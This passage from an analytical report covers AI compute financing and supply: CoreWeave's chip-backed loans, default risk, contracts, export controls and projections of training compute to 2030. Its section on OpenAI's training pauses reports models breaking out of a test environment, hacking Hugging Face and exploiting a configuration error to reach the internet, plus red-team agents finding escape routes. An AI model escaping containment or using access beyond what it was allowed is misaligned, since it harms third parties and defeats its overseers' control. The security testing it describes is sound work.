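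An SPV borrows the money, buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Georgia and pledges them to the lenders as collateral. Meta has contracted to use the chips, and its payments go towards the interest and repay the loan over six years. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, these lenders would have first claim on the chips and on Meta's payments, and ordinary bondholders would have a claim only on what remained. Each new loan like this lets CoreWeave borrow cheaply but reduces what its existing bondholders could recover in a bankruptcy.

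The lenders still depend on CoreWeave to deliver the service, because customers owe money only if it does, as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *CoreWeave* (2026). A late site can therefore delay the payments meant to repay the loan. Loan terms also vary by customer. One earlier loan advances up to 90% against one class of contract, which press reports identify as Microsoft's, and 75% against another, which they identify as OpenAI's.

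Until recently, only specialist lenders made loans backed by chips. In May 2026, CoreWeave raised $3.1 billion through the first such loan that banks sold widely to investors, who can trade their shares of it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Selling the loans this way brings in more money, but it also spreads the risk to investors who may know little about chips.

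In August, CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, backed by customer contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). This is a new risk, because the contracts behind its earlier loans lasted until the debt was due, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains. With level payments at 8% interest (a hypothetical schedule), CoreWeave would still owe 45% of the loan, or about $1.2 billion, after three years. It would have to repay that by renting out three-year-old chips at the market price at that time.

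### The risk of default and the central banks' warnings

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. Its yearly price roughly equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. UA.News reports that insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 12.9% a year at one point. If lenders lost 60% of their money in a default, which is the usual assumption, the chance of default within five years would be

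1 − (1 − 0.129 ÷ 0.6)⁵ ≈ 70%

The Business Times reported a similar figure in late November. The figure is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. It also depends on the assumed loss. If lenders lost 80%, the same price would imply a 58% chance. UDN reported that the cost of insurance fell by more than two points in the first week of December but was still over twice its June level.

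Official bodies had begun warning about AI debt roughly a year earlier. In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside finance, mostly debt. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could then cause losses on loans too. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. Interest rates on these loans were close to those on other private loans, so the economists suspected that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

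The International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was less worried. He said in October 2025 that an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies had not paid for the boom with debt. That argument has weakened since, because hyperscalers alone borrowed $296 billion in 2026. The BIS economists' suspicion fits some borrowers better than others. Investors who demand 16% from CoreWeave are clearly not ignoring the risk, but those who accept 7% on a loan secured on its chips are relying heavily on Meta.

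### How a fall in demand would reach new construction

On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running about 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. CoreWeave, which has OpenAI as one of its largest customers, lost almost 8% of its market value that day, according to the German article *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Fakti.bg reports that net debt at IREN, a smaller neocloud, grew from $216 million to $4.43 billion and that its shares fell by 42% within a month.

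If demand for AI fell, developers would probably first stop signing new contracts, though many existing ones would oblige them to keep paying. Neoclouds would then have no new contracts to secure cheap loans. They could try to sell unsecured bonds, but CoreWeave's finance chief has ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Neoclouds would therefore cancel or postpone their next chip orders, and builders of unfinished sites would lose their tenants.

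New construction could shrink this way within months while nearly all the installed chips kept running. CoreWeave's cash from operations covered about a seventh of its third-quarter capital spending. Without loans, prepayments or new shares, it would have had to cut construction by more than four-fifths. Hyperscalers could continue for longer because they have other profits, but they were also spending more than their operations brought in.

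A default would wipe out much of shareholders' and unsecured lenders' money, but the chips, buildings and substations would still be there. Once a company has bought a chip, the purchase price no longer affects whether the chip is worth running. In the earlier example, running costs are only $0.36 per rented hour, so even a bankrupt owner has reason to keep the chip on if it rents for more than that. Secured lenders could also hire another operator to serve a customer such as Meta.

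Suppose that a new owner buys the $50,000 chip and its share of the site for $10,000 and expects to use it for three more years. At 10% interest and 80% utilisation, it breaks even at

($10,000 × 0.402 + $2,500) ÷ 7,008 ≈ $0.93 an hour

AI developers would get cheap compute, but companies that need to earn $2.24 an hour to pay for new chips would have little reason to order any until customers were using all the cheap ones.

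## Contracts, chip allocation and government decisions

A company may hesitate to order chips for 2028 because second-hand compute is cheap, or because it can't be sure that anyone will have a powered building ready for them. A power company may likewise hesitate to build a substation, which earns almost nothing without a data centre. As a result, a chip maker, a power company and an AI developer can all refuse to build something that would make money for each of them.

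Suppose each has to spend $10 billion, and gets back $15 billion if all three build but only $5 billion if either of the others backs out (invented figures). A company then breaks even if it gives the whole project a 50% chance. If it thinks each of the other two is 70% likely to build, the chance that both do is

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

and it stays out. At 90% each, the chance rises to 81% and the company can expect $13.1 billion back. Contracts are the usual way to get from 70% to 90%.

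### Take-or-pay contracts and prepayments

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it:

payment = price × max(amount used, guaranteed minimum)

The utility AEP Ohio requires such contracts from new data centres above 25 megawatts. Ohio's regulator approved the terms in July 2025. A data centre must pay for at least 85% of the energy it said it would need, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 therefore pays for 85. The data centre must also prove that it can afford this and pay an exit fee if it cancels. Requests for power in AEP Ohio's area then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects that dropped out may have moved to other states, but many were probably never likely to be built.

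Prepayments help the supplier more, because it gets money before it builds. In November 2025 the neocloud IREN announced a contract to supply Microsoft with Nvidia chips in Childress, Texas.

| Term | Microsoft's contract with IREN |
|---|---|
| Total value | $9.7 billion over about five years |
| Prepayment | 20%, or $1.94 billion |
| Capacity | About 200 megawatts |
| Equipment IREN has to buy | $5.8 billion |
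| Microsoft's way out | It can cancel if IREN misses delivery dates |

The prepayment covers a third of the equipment cost, and IREN has to raise the rest. Microsoft takes most of the risk that demand falls, and IREN takes the risk that construction finishes late.

A supplier can also guarantee a customer's sales. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Lenders will rely on such a promise only if they trust the company behind it. *'Heroes have flaws'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after Jensen Huang's resignation, Altman said people still trust Nvidia's guarantees.

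Some reservations are much less binding. The Indian Express' *'Terrible' to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports that AI companies get first access to scarce memory through long-term deals, and that projects such as Stargate have reserved much of the world's output for the next few years. Stargate's commitment may be weaker than that. When OpenAI announced its memory plans with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025, the companies had signed letters of intent and set a target of 900,000 wafers a month. A memory maker that builds a fab based on a letter of intent bears most of the risk itself.

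### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

In the 1990s Procter & Gamble noticed that distributors' orders for its nappies varied far more than sales in shops, although babies used them at a steady rate. Its own orders for materials varied even more. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traced this "bullwhip effect" to four causes. Companies read a jump in orders as a jump in demand, they order in large batches, they stock up when prices are low, and they exaggerate their needs when goods are scarce.

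Scarcity matters most for AI chips. Suppose a supplier can make 6 units and shares them out in proportion to orders:

buyer's share = 6 × buyer's order ÷ all orders

A supplier has 6 units and divides them in proportion to orders between two buyers who need 4 each. If both order 4, each gets 3. If one orders 8 instead, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. The second buyer learns to order 8 as well, and each gets 3 again, but orders now total 16 units when the buyers need only 8. If the supplier expands capacity to 16, the buyers cancel half their orders.

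Lee and colleagues suggested allocating scarce goods according to past purchases instead of current orders, and making cancellation costly, as take-or-pay contracts do. Allocating by past purchases removes buyers' reason to exaggerate their orders, but it would make it harder for a new AI developer to get any chips.

### Altman's warning about counting one customer several times

Suppliers can overbuild even if nobody places a false order. Suppose three chip makers each expect to win a customer that needs 4 gigawatts of chips, and each builds enough capacity for the full order. If the customer later divides its order among them, they will have built 12 gigawatts of capacity to meet 4 gigawatts of demand.

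| | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned (gigawatts) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Sold (gigawatts) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unused (gigawatts) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Each chipmaker's plan is reasonable on its own, because any of the three could win the whole order. But at Dylan Patel's ratio of 55,000 3-nanometre wafers per gigawatt, together they would ask TSMC for 660,000 wafers and need only 220,000. The whole AI industry seems to have used about 660,000 in 2026. The surplus would disappear if the customer signed firm contracts for 2, 1 and 1 gigawatts before the chipmakers reserved their wafers.

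Altman described this problem at an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November 2026. He said many chip makers are talking to the silicon supply chain "assuming that we're going to buy all of their ...". Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI*, adds that Altman still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run but was worried about timing. In a longer version in Chinese, 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explains that for a long time there was essentially one chip supplier, so anyone planning wafer capacity could estimate total demand fairly well by asking companies like OpenAI what they needed. Now several suppliers get the same answer, and each treats that total as demand for its own chips.

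OpenAI helped to create the overlap. Nvidia counts on about 12 gigawatts of OpenAI's deployments through 2030, according to Duprey. OpenAI also ordered 6 gigawatts from AMD over five years, and in return got an option to buy a large block of AMD's shares almost for free (The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom*). In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced another 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs itself. The first of these, the inference chip Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026 (Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026)). The Information also reports that OpenAI placed a $10 billion order with the chip firm Cerebras.

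The three largest deals add up to 28 gigawatts. The Indian Express cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, that would build

$750 billion ÷ $32 billion ≈ 23 gigawatts

This comparison is rough. OpenAI rents much of its compute, so by 2030 it will have paid only part of the cost of the newest sites, which would let it use more than 23 gigawatts. But some of the money also goes to electricity and chips it already rents. OpenAI could perhaps take most of the 28 gigawatts, but it has little room to buy more.

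Suppliers' order books suggest the opposite. Micron told investors it has no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance". Coherent, which makes optical parts for data-centre networks, has sold nearly all its 2027 output, and its customers are placing orders for 2028. These reports are weaker evidence than they look because many of the orders depend on the same few AI developers. If OpenAI cut its plans, Nvidia, AMD, Micron and Coherent could all lose sales at once.

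### Who gets scarce chips

Chip companies rarely auction their output. TSMC says it avoids sudden price rises, and at its usual prices customers want more wafers than it can make. TSMC and Nvidia then have to choose between customers, and it makes sense to favour those that order early, buy in volume and will still be customers in five years.

Hyperscalers meet all these conditions. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, and their spending is likely to keep it that way. The first four spent over $206 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, about 14 times as much as CoreWeave.

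AI companies often use chips owned by other companies, sometimes by competitors. Anthropic rents compute from Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI models. It also uses Colossus 1, the older Memphis site of SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. A company rents chips to a rival when the rival will pay more than the owner would earn by using them itself. SpaceXAI can probably spare Colossus 1 more easily because it also has the much larger Colossus 2. Renting lets Anthropic grow without waiting for its own buildings, but the owners may want their chips back when the contracts end.

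Altman has defended giving AI companies priority access to memory. He called it "quite terrible" for people to keep scarce memory in computers that use it 5% of the time. A data centre that used the same memory 80% of the time would get 16 times as much work from it. That arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out that people also buy memory to have it available when they need it and to keep their data at home. OpenAI would also be among the first to benefit if people bought less memory.

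### Export controls on chips and equipment

Governments have a more direct effect on who can buy chips. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, and the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines there. Chinese fabs can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. The controls are probably a large part of why Huawei had only a 3% share of compute shipments in late 2025, though Huawei also started behind Nvidia and Google.

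Export controls can waste chips as well as redirect them. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, but in April 2025 the government required an export licence for it. That quarter, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments and missed out on $2.5 billion of sales.

A Chinese company could still rent chips it was not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (which shares its initials with the central banks' BIS) issued a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered the rule. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

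Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 at 8 bits, that is

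1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

A site of that size needs only about one megawatt. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 750 H100s would take about 50 years to train Grok 4, but they could serve a fair number of users. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore try to rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected sites. That would work much better for inference than for training, which needs fast links between chips.

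The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which puts the deadline at about 17 February 2027. It is too early to measure the effect. In a shortage, other customers would probably rent most of the chips that Chinese companies give up, so the rule may change who uses compute more than it changes the total supply.

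The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### Subsidies, public computers and war

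The American CHIPS Act of 2022 gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona fabs, about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to invest there. A tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, is worth more. A fab with $20 billion of eligible spending can save $7 billion. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the Act, so the grants can't be the only reason it went there. Subsidies seem to affect where TSMC builds more than how much it builds, at least while cleanrooms take years to finish and ASML's machines are in short supply.

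Public computing programmes help researchers who can't outbid companies, but they are far smaller than the companies' data centres. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100, which gives it about half a percent of the compute at Stargate Abilene. The European Commission's 2025 plan is much larger, with up to five "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each. If Europe builds all five, their combined compute would be comparable to that of one of today's largest American sites, or a few of them if the chips are much faster than H100s.

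No subsidy so far has come close to replacing Taiwan's chip production. TSMC dominates advanced logic production, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. If a blockade stopped Taiwan's exports, the chips already in data centres would keep running, but the supply of new ones would collapse. Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap for years. Even the Arizona fab does not make the United States independent, because TSMC has sent wafers from there back to Taiwan for packaging.

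Conflict in the Gulf would affect chips less directly. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and has supplied roughly a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. Taiwan can store enough gas for only a couple of weeks, so a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could threaten its electricity supply.

The war in Ukraine gives some reason to think chipmakers could cope with a shortage of gases such as helium. In 2022 the invasion shut two companies that had made about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Prices rose several-fold, but fabs kept running on stocks and found other suppliers. This example doesn't carry over to a loss of chips from Taiwan, because nobody keeps a large stock of the newest accelerators.

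### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by holding back compute it already had. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security work as a whole.

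When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, so OpenAI was probably still using many of the chips. More chips would not have shortened the delay to the paused runs.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not announce it until 23 October. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports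 that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those by late October.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more in the long run. The company estimates that it takes about 20% on top of the inference compute it watches, so a fixed number of chips can do only

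1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much of that work as before. Over a year, the missing 17% is equal to about 61 days. This applies only to work that OpenAI monitors, mainly reinforcement learning and tests in which its strongest models use tools, and the overhead varies a lot between tasks. Cheaper monitoring would let OpenAI do more of this work without buying a single extra chip.

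## How much AI computing power can be built by 2030

The number of AI chips in the world in 2030 depends on how long suppliers can keep increasing output at the current rate. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs that growth slowed during that period, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant, and they may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

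Other measures have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, May 2026) provides the figures for OpenAI and for the world's stock of AI computing power, and describes its estimates for individual developers as tentative.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| World's stock of AI compute | About 3-fold | 2025 |
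| OpenAI's compute | About 4-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Largest language-model training run | About 5-fold (range 4 to 6) | Since 2020 |

### Why the growth rates differ

The stock grew faster than new sales because new capacity had grown about sixfold in 2023, leaving the existing stock small relative to each year's additions. If factories made 1 unit of compute in 2022, 6 in 2023 and 2.5 times the previous year's output in each later year, the stock would grow 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026, with its annual growth approaching 2.5-fold. The stock's threefold growth in 2025 therefore probably won't last unless sales growth speeds up again.

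OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's total, so its share rose. You's estimates put it at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

A single training run can grow faster still:

growth of the largest run = growth of the stock × growth of the run's share of it × growth of the run's length

If the world's installed AI compute triples, and a frontier training run uses a share of it that is 1.2 times as large for 1.4 times as long, the compute used in the run grows about fivefold. The share has had plenty of room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it lasts.

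The leading developers don't publish how much compute they use to train their models, so it isn't known whether the fivefold trend continued in 2026. The researcher You warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run with a usable estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, limit by limit

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. For power and chips, it projected the total supply, multiplied it by the share that one developer could devote to one run, and converted the result into a number of operations. It drew the uncertain quantities at random from ranges, as in its estimates of chip supply, but this time it linked some of the draws because heavy spending on chips will probably come with heavy spending on power.

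| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays in current networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

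Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 of those gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 gigawatts towards a single run.

**Chips.** Production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In the middle case, one developer could train on about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

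**Data.** A common rule for language models is that training takes 6 operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of data, and that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. The web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations

Images and video might roughly double the training data. Since the model should grow with the data, twice the data supports four times the compute. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence for it was mixed.

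**Latency** limits how large a model can be trained in a given time. Training processes data in batches, one at a time. Each batch passes through all the model's layers and back, and at every layer the chips have to wait for one another. On an eight-GPU server, this wait is at least 110 microseconds per layer. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so above some size a training run can't finish within nine months, however many chips it uses. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which the model learns less from each extra example.

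Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a similar increase to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### How the assumptions have held up

The power estimate now looks cautious. The sites in Epoch AI's database, mostly in the United States, already had 15.7 gigawatts of capacity in November 2026, so capacity could reach 30 gigawatts well before 2030. Single campuses have passed one gigawatt, as Epoch AI expected.

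The estimate for chips has done well overall. Besides the growth in numbers, Epoch AI assumed that each new chip would become 44% faster a year. Together these give

1.30 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 and 2.00 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9

so it expected new compute to grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and the measured 2.5-fold is inside that range. It was less successful with logic wafers. It assumed that data-centre GPUs would take about 20% of advanced wafers and that wafers would not be the main limit, but by 2026 AI was taking more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output.

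The 2024 calculation is weakest in its assumptions about how AI capacity is divided. It assumes that one training run can use about 26% of all AI capacity, ten times the 2.5% in *AI in 2030*. It also assumes that developers use 80% of their compute for training, but Epoch AI later found that 60–80% had gone to inference. If the largest company used only 30% for training, the power available for that training would fall from 8 gigawatts to 3.

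Even so, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is feasible. It would use 400 times as much compute as training Grok 4 did. xAI released Grok 4 in mid-2025.

| Growth of the largest run per year | When it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | Spring 2029 |
| 4-fold | Late 2029 |
| 3-fold | End of 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | Early 2032 |

Growth in the largest training run can therefore slow from fivefold to threefold, and the run will still reach that size by 2030. If it grows only as fast as new chip sales, it will reach that size about a year late.

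*AI in 2030* extrapolates the past trend to about 10²⁹ operations, half the 2024 figure, and 10 gigawatts of power. That much compute is 200 times Grok 4's, though the paper describes it as 1,000 times that of the leading models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, use 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, it would cost closer to $290 billion.

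*AI in 2030* finds no technical limit that would clearly stop the trend and names investment as the main uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* is less definite and treats three outcomes as plausible before 2030: slower progress because of data or energy shortages, steady progress, and faster progress.

### What each rate of growth would cost

The growth of new compute is the product of two rates:

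compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth

A common estimate is that compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year, as hyperscalers' capex has, new compute grows 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2-fold. For new compute to grow fourfold, spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1-fold.

The measured growth of 2.5-fold is higher than 2.2 because price-performance has recently improved faster. Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found an improvement of 49% a year since 2023 (between 36% and 66%). With that figure, 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5. Price-performance improved by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The annual rate could easily fall back towards 30% between chip generations, and it doesn't cover buildings and power equipment, which don't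 get cheaper that quickly.

The next table extends different growth rates to 2030. It assumes that companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and bought another 33 million in 2026, which is 2.5 times as many as in 2025. It also assumes that chips sold in 2026 need as much power per H100-equivalent as those at Colossus 2 (0.84 kilowatts), and that after 2026 compute per watt improves by 40% a year and price-performance by 49%.

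| Yearly growth of new compute after 2026 | Total sold by end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Power for chips sold in 2026–2030 (gigawatts) | Spending in 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2,200 | 610 | 8 times |
| 2-fold | 1,050 | 320 | 3.2 times |
| 1.5-fold | 460 | 160 | About the same |
| None | 190 | 80 | A fifth |

(The chips sold in 2026 need about 28 gigawatts in this calculation, compared with the earlier figure of 12 for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which leaves out Blackwell.)

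The present growth rate almost certainly can't last until 2030. It would take more than half of America's peak generating capacity, and annual AI capital spending would have to reach about $8 trillion, up from the nearly $1 trillion that You expects in 2026. At the low end, growth of 1.5-fold needs no extra spending, because better chips provide it. But it still needs around 160 gigawatts, somewhat more than the world would have if AI in the United States reached 100 gigawatts and the country kept its three-quarters share of the world total.

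A total of roughly half a billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030 therefore looks realistic. That is about 25 times the number sold by the end of 2025. Reaching a billion would require spending to triple and power to be added about twice as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case for America implies. Chips that save more power than assumed would help raise the total, while a collapse in AI investment would bring it closer to the bottom row.

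A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, or slightly fewer, according to the 2024 study. That is about 4% of a world total of half a billion. A developer could therefore train such a model without an unusually large share of the world's chips, if it could get them to work together.

### How long developers can outgrow the world

You's article is about what happens when a few developers keep growing faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, they probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and other companies' cloud work.

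If two developers start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share after *t* years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. From then on they can hardly grow faster than the total.

The calculation assumes that the total stock of AI computing power triples each year, as it did in 2025. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as new sales suggest, the developers' share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year and passes 80% in three years. The developers would run out of room to increase their share around the end of 2028 instead of 2030.

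They may not reach 80%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for search, advertising and their own models. Chinese companies' chips are mostly unavailable to them too. But a developer near this limit can still make its largest training run bigger by moving chips from inference and experiments, which leaves less compute for its customers and researchers.

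To keep growing fourfold after that, developers would need the whole industry's spending to grow about threefold a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion by 2029, about 8% of the world's economic output. In You's view, this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. He doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending adds chips every year and each generation of chips is better.

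### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in AI computing power would slow well before the money ran out. Investors prefer to build in stages, each perhaps ten times larger than the last, and to see how the resulting products sell before paying for the next stage. Larger stages take longer to build, so investors make fewer of these decisions per decade.

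| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | New equipment in existing fabs | About 2 years |
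| $300 billion | New fabs | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, though this is rough, since they later mention eight months. If the trend at the time had continued, a developer would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it to about 2035. Going from OpenAI's $15 billion of compute in 2025 to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give 2032. The 2035 date depends on the delays accumulating from one stage to the next.

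So far developers have started each stage before the previous one paid off. Anthropic committed $895 billion while still making an operating loss, and Amazon has built New Carlisle in overlapping batches. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size typically took up to two years. Edelman and Ho concede that companies can shorten lead times, for example by applying for permits before they have the money. They also think a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two after growth in its total compute slows.

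The argument is most persuasive for fabs. A developer can order a second data center before the first one has tenants, but TSMC still needs three to five years to build a new fab. If the argument is right, developers should want more chips in 2027 and 2028 than converted production lines can make.

### The longest useful training run

Developers can also do more training with the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

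This source of growth has a limit, because a run that starts later can use better methods and chips. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. If it starts *L* years before, it gets *L* years of computing, but with the methods and chips of *L* years ago. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips' price-performance 1.35-fold. The value of the run is then proportional to

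L ÷ (3 × 1.35)ᴸ

which is highest at

L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

That matches Epoch AI's median. Because both rates are uncertain, the longest sensible training run could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. If the past trend continues, developers would reach the limit around May 2027 (between August 2025 and September 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

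Developers may have stopped much earlier. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. Developers could therefore lengthen a run fourfold if chips became very scarce. But shorter runs make the 2024 estimate harder to reach. A 5-gigawatt campus would need more than 300 days to perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and in two months it could perform only about 4 × 10²⁸.

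### Training one model at several sites

If training runs can't get longer, they need more chips at once, and one site may not have enough power for them. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Training that grew fivefold a year would soon outgrow any single site, so developers would have to link several.

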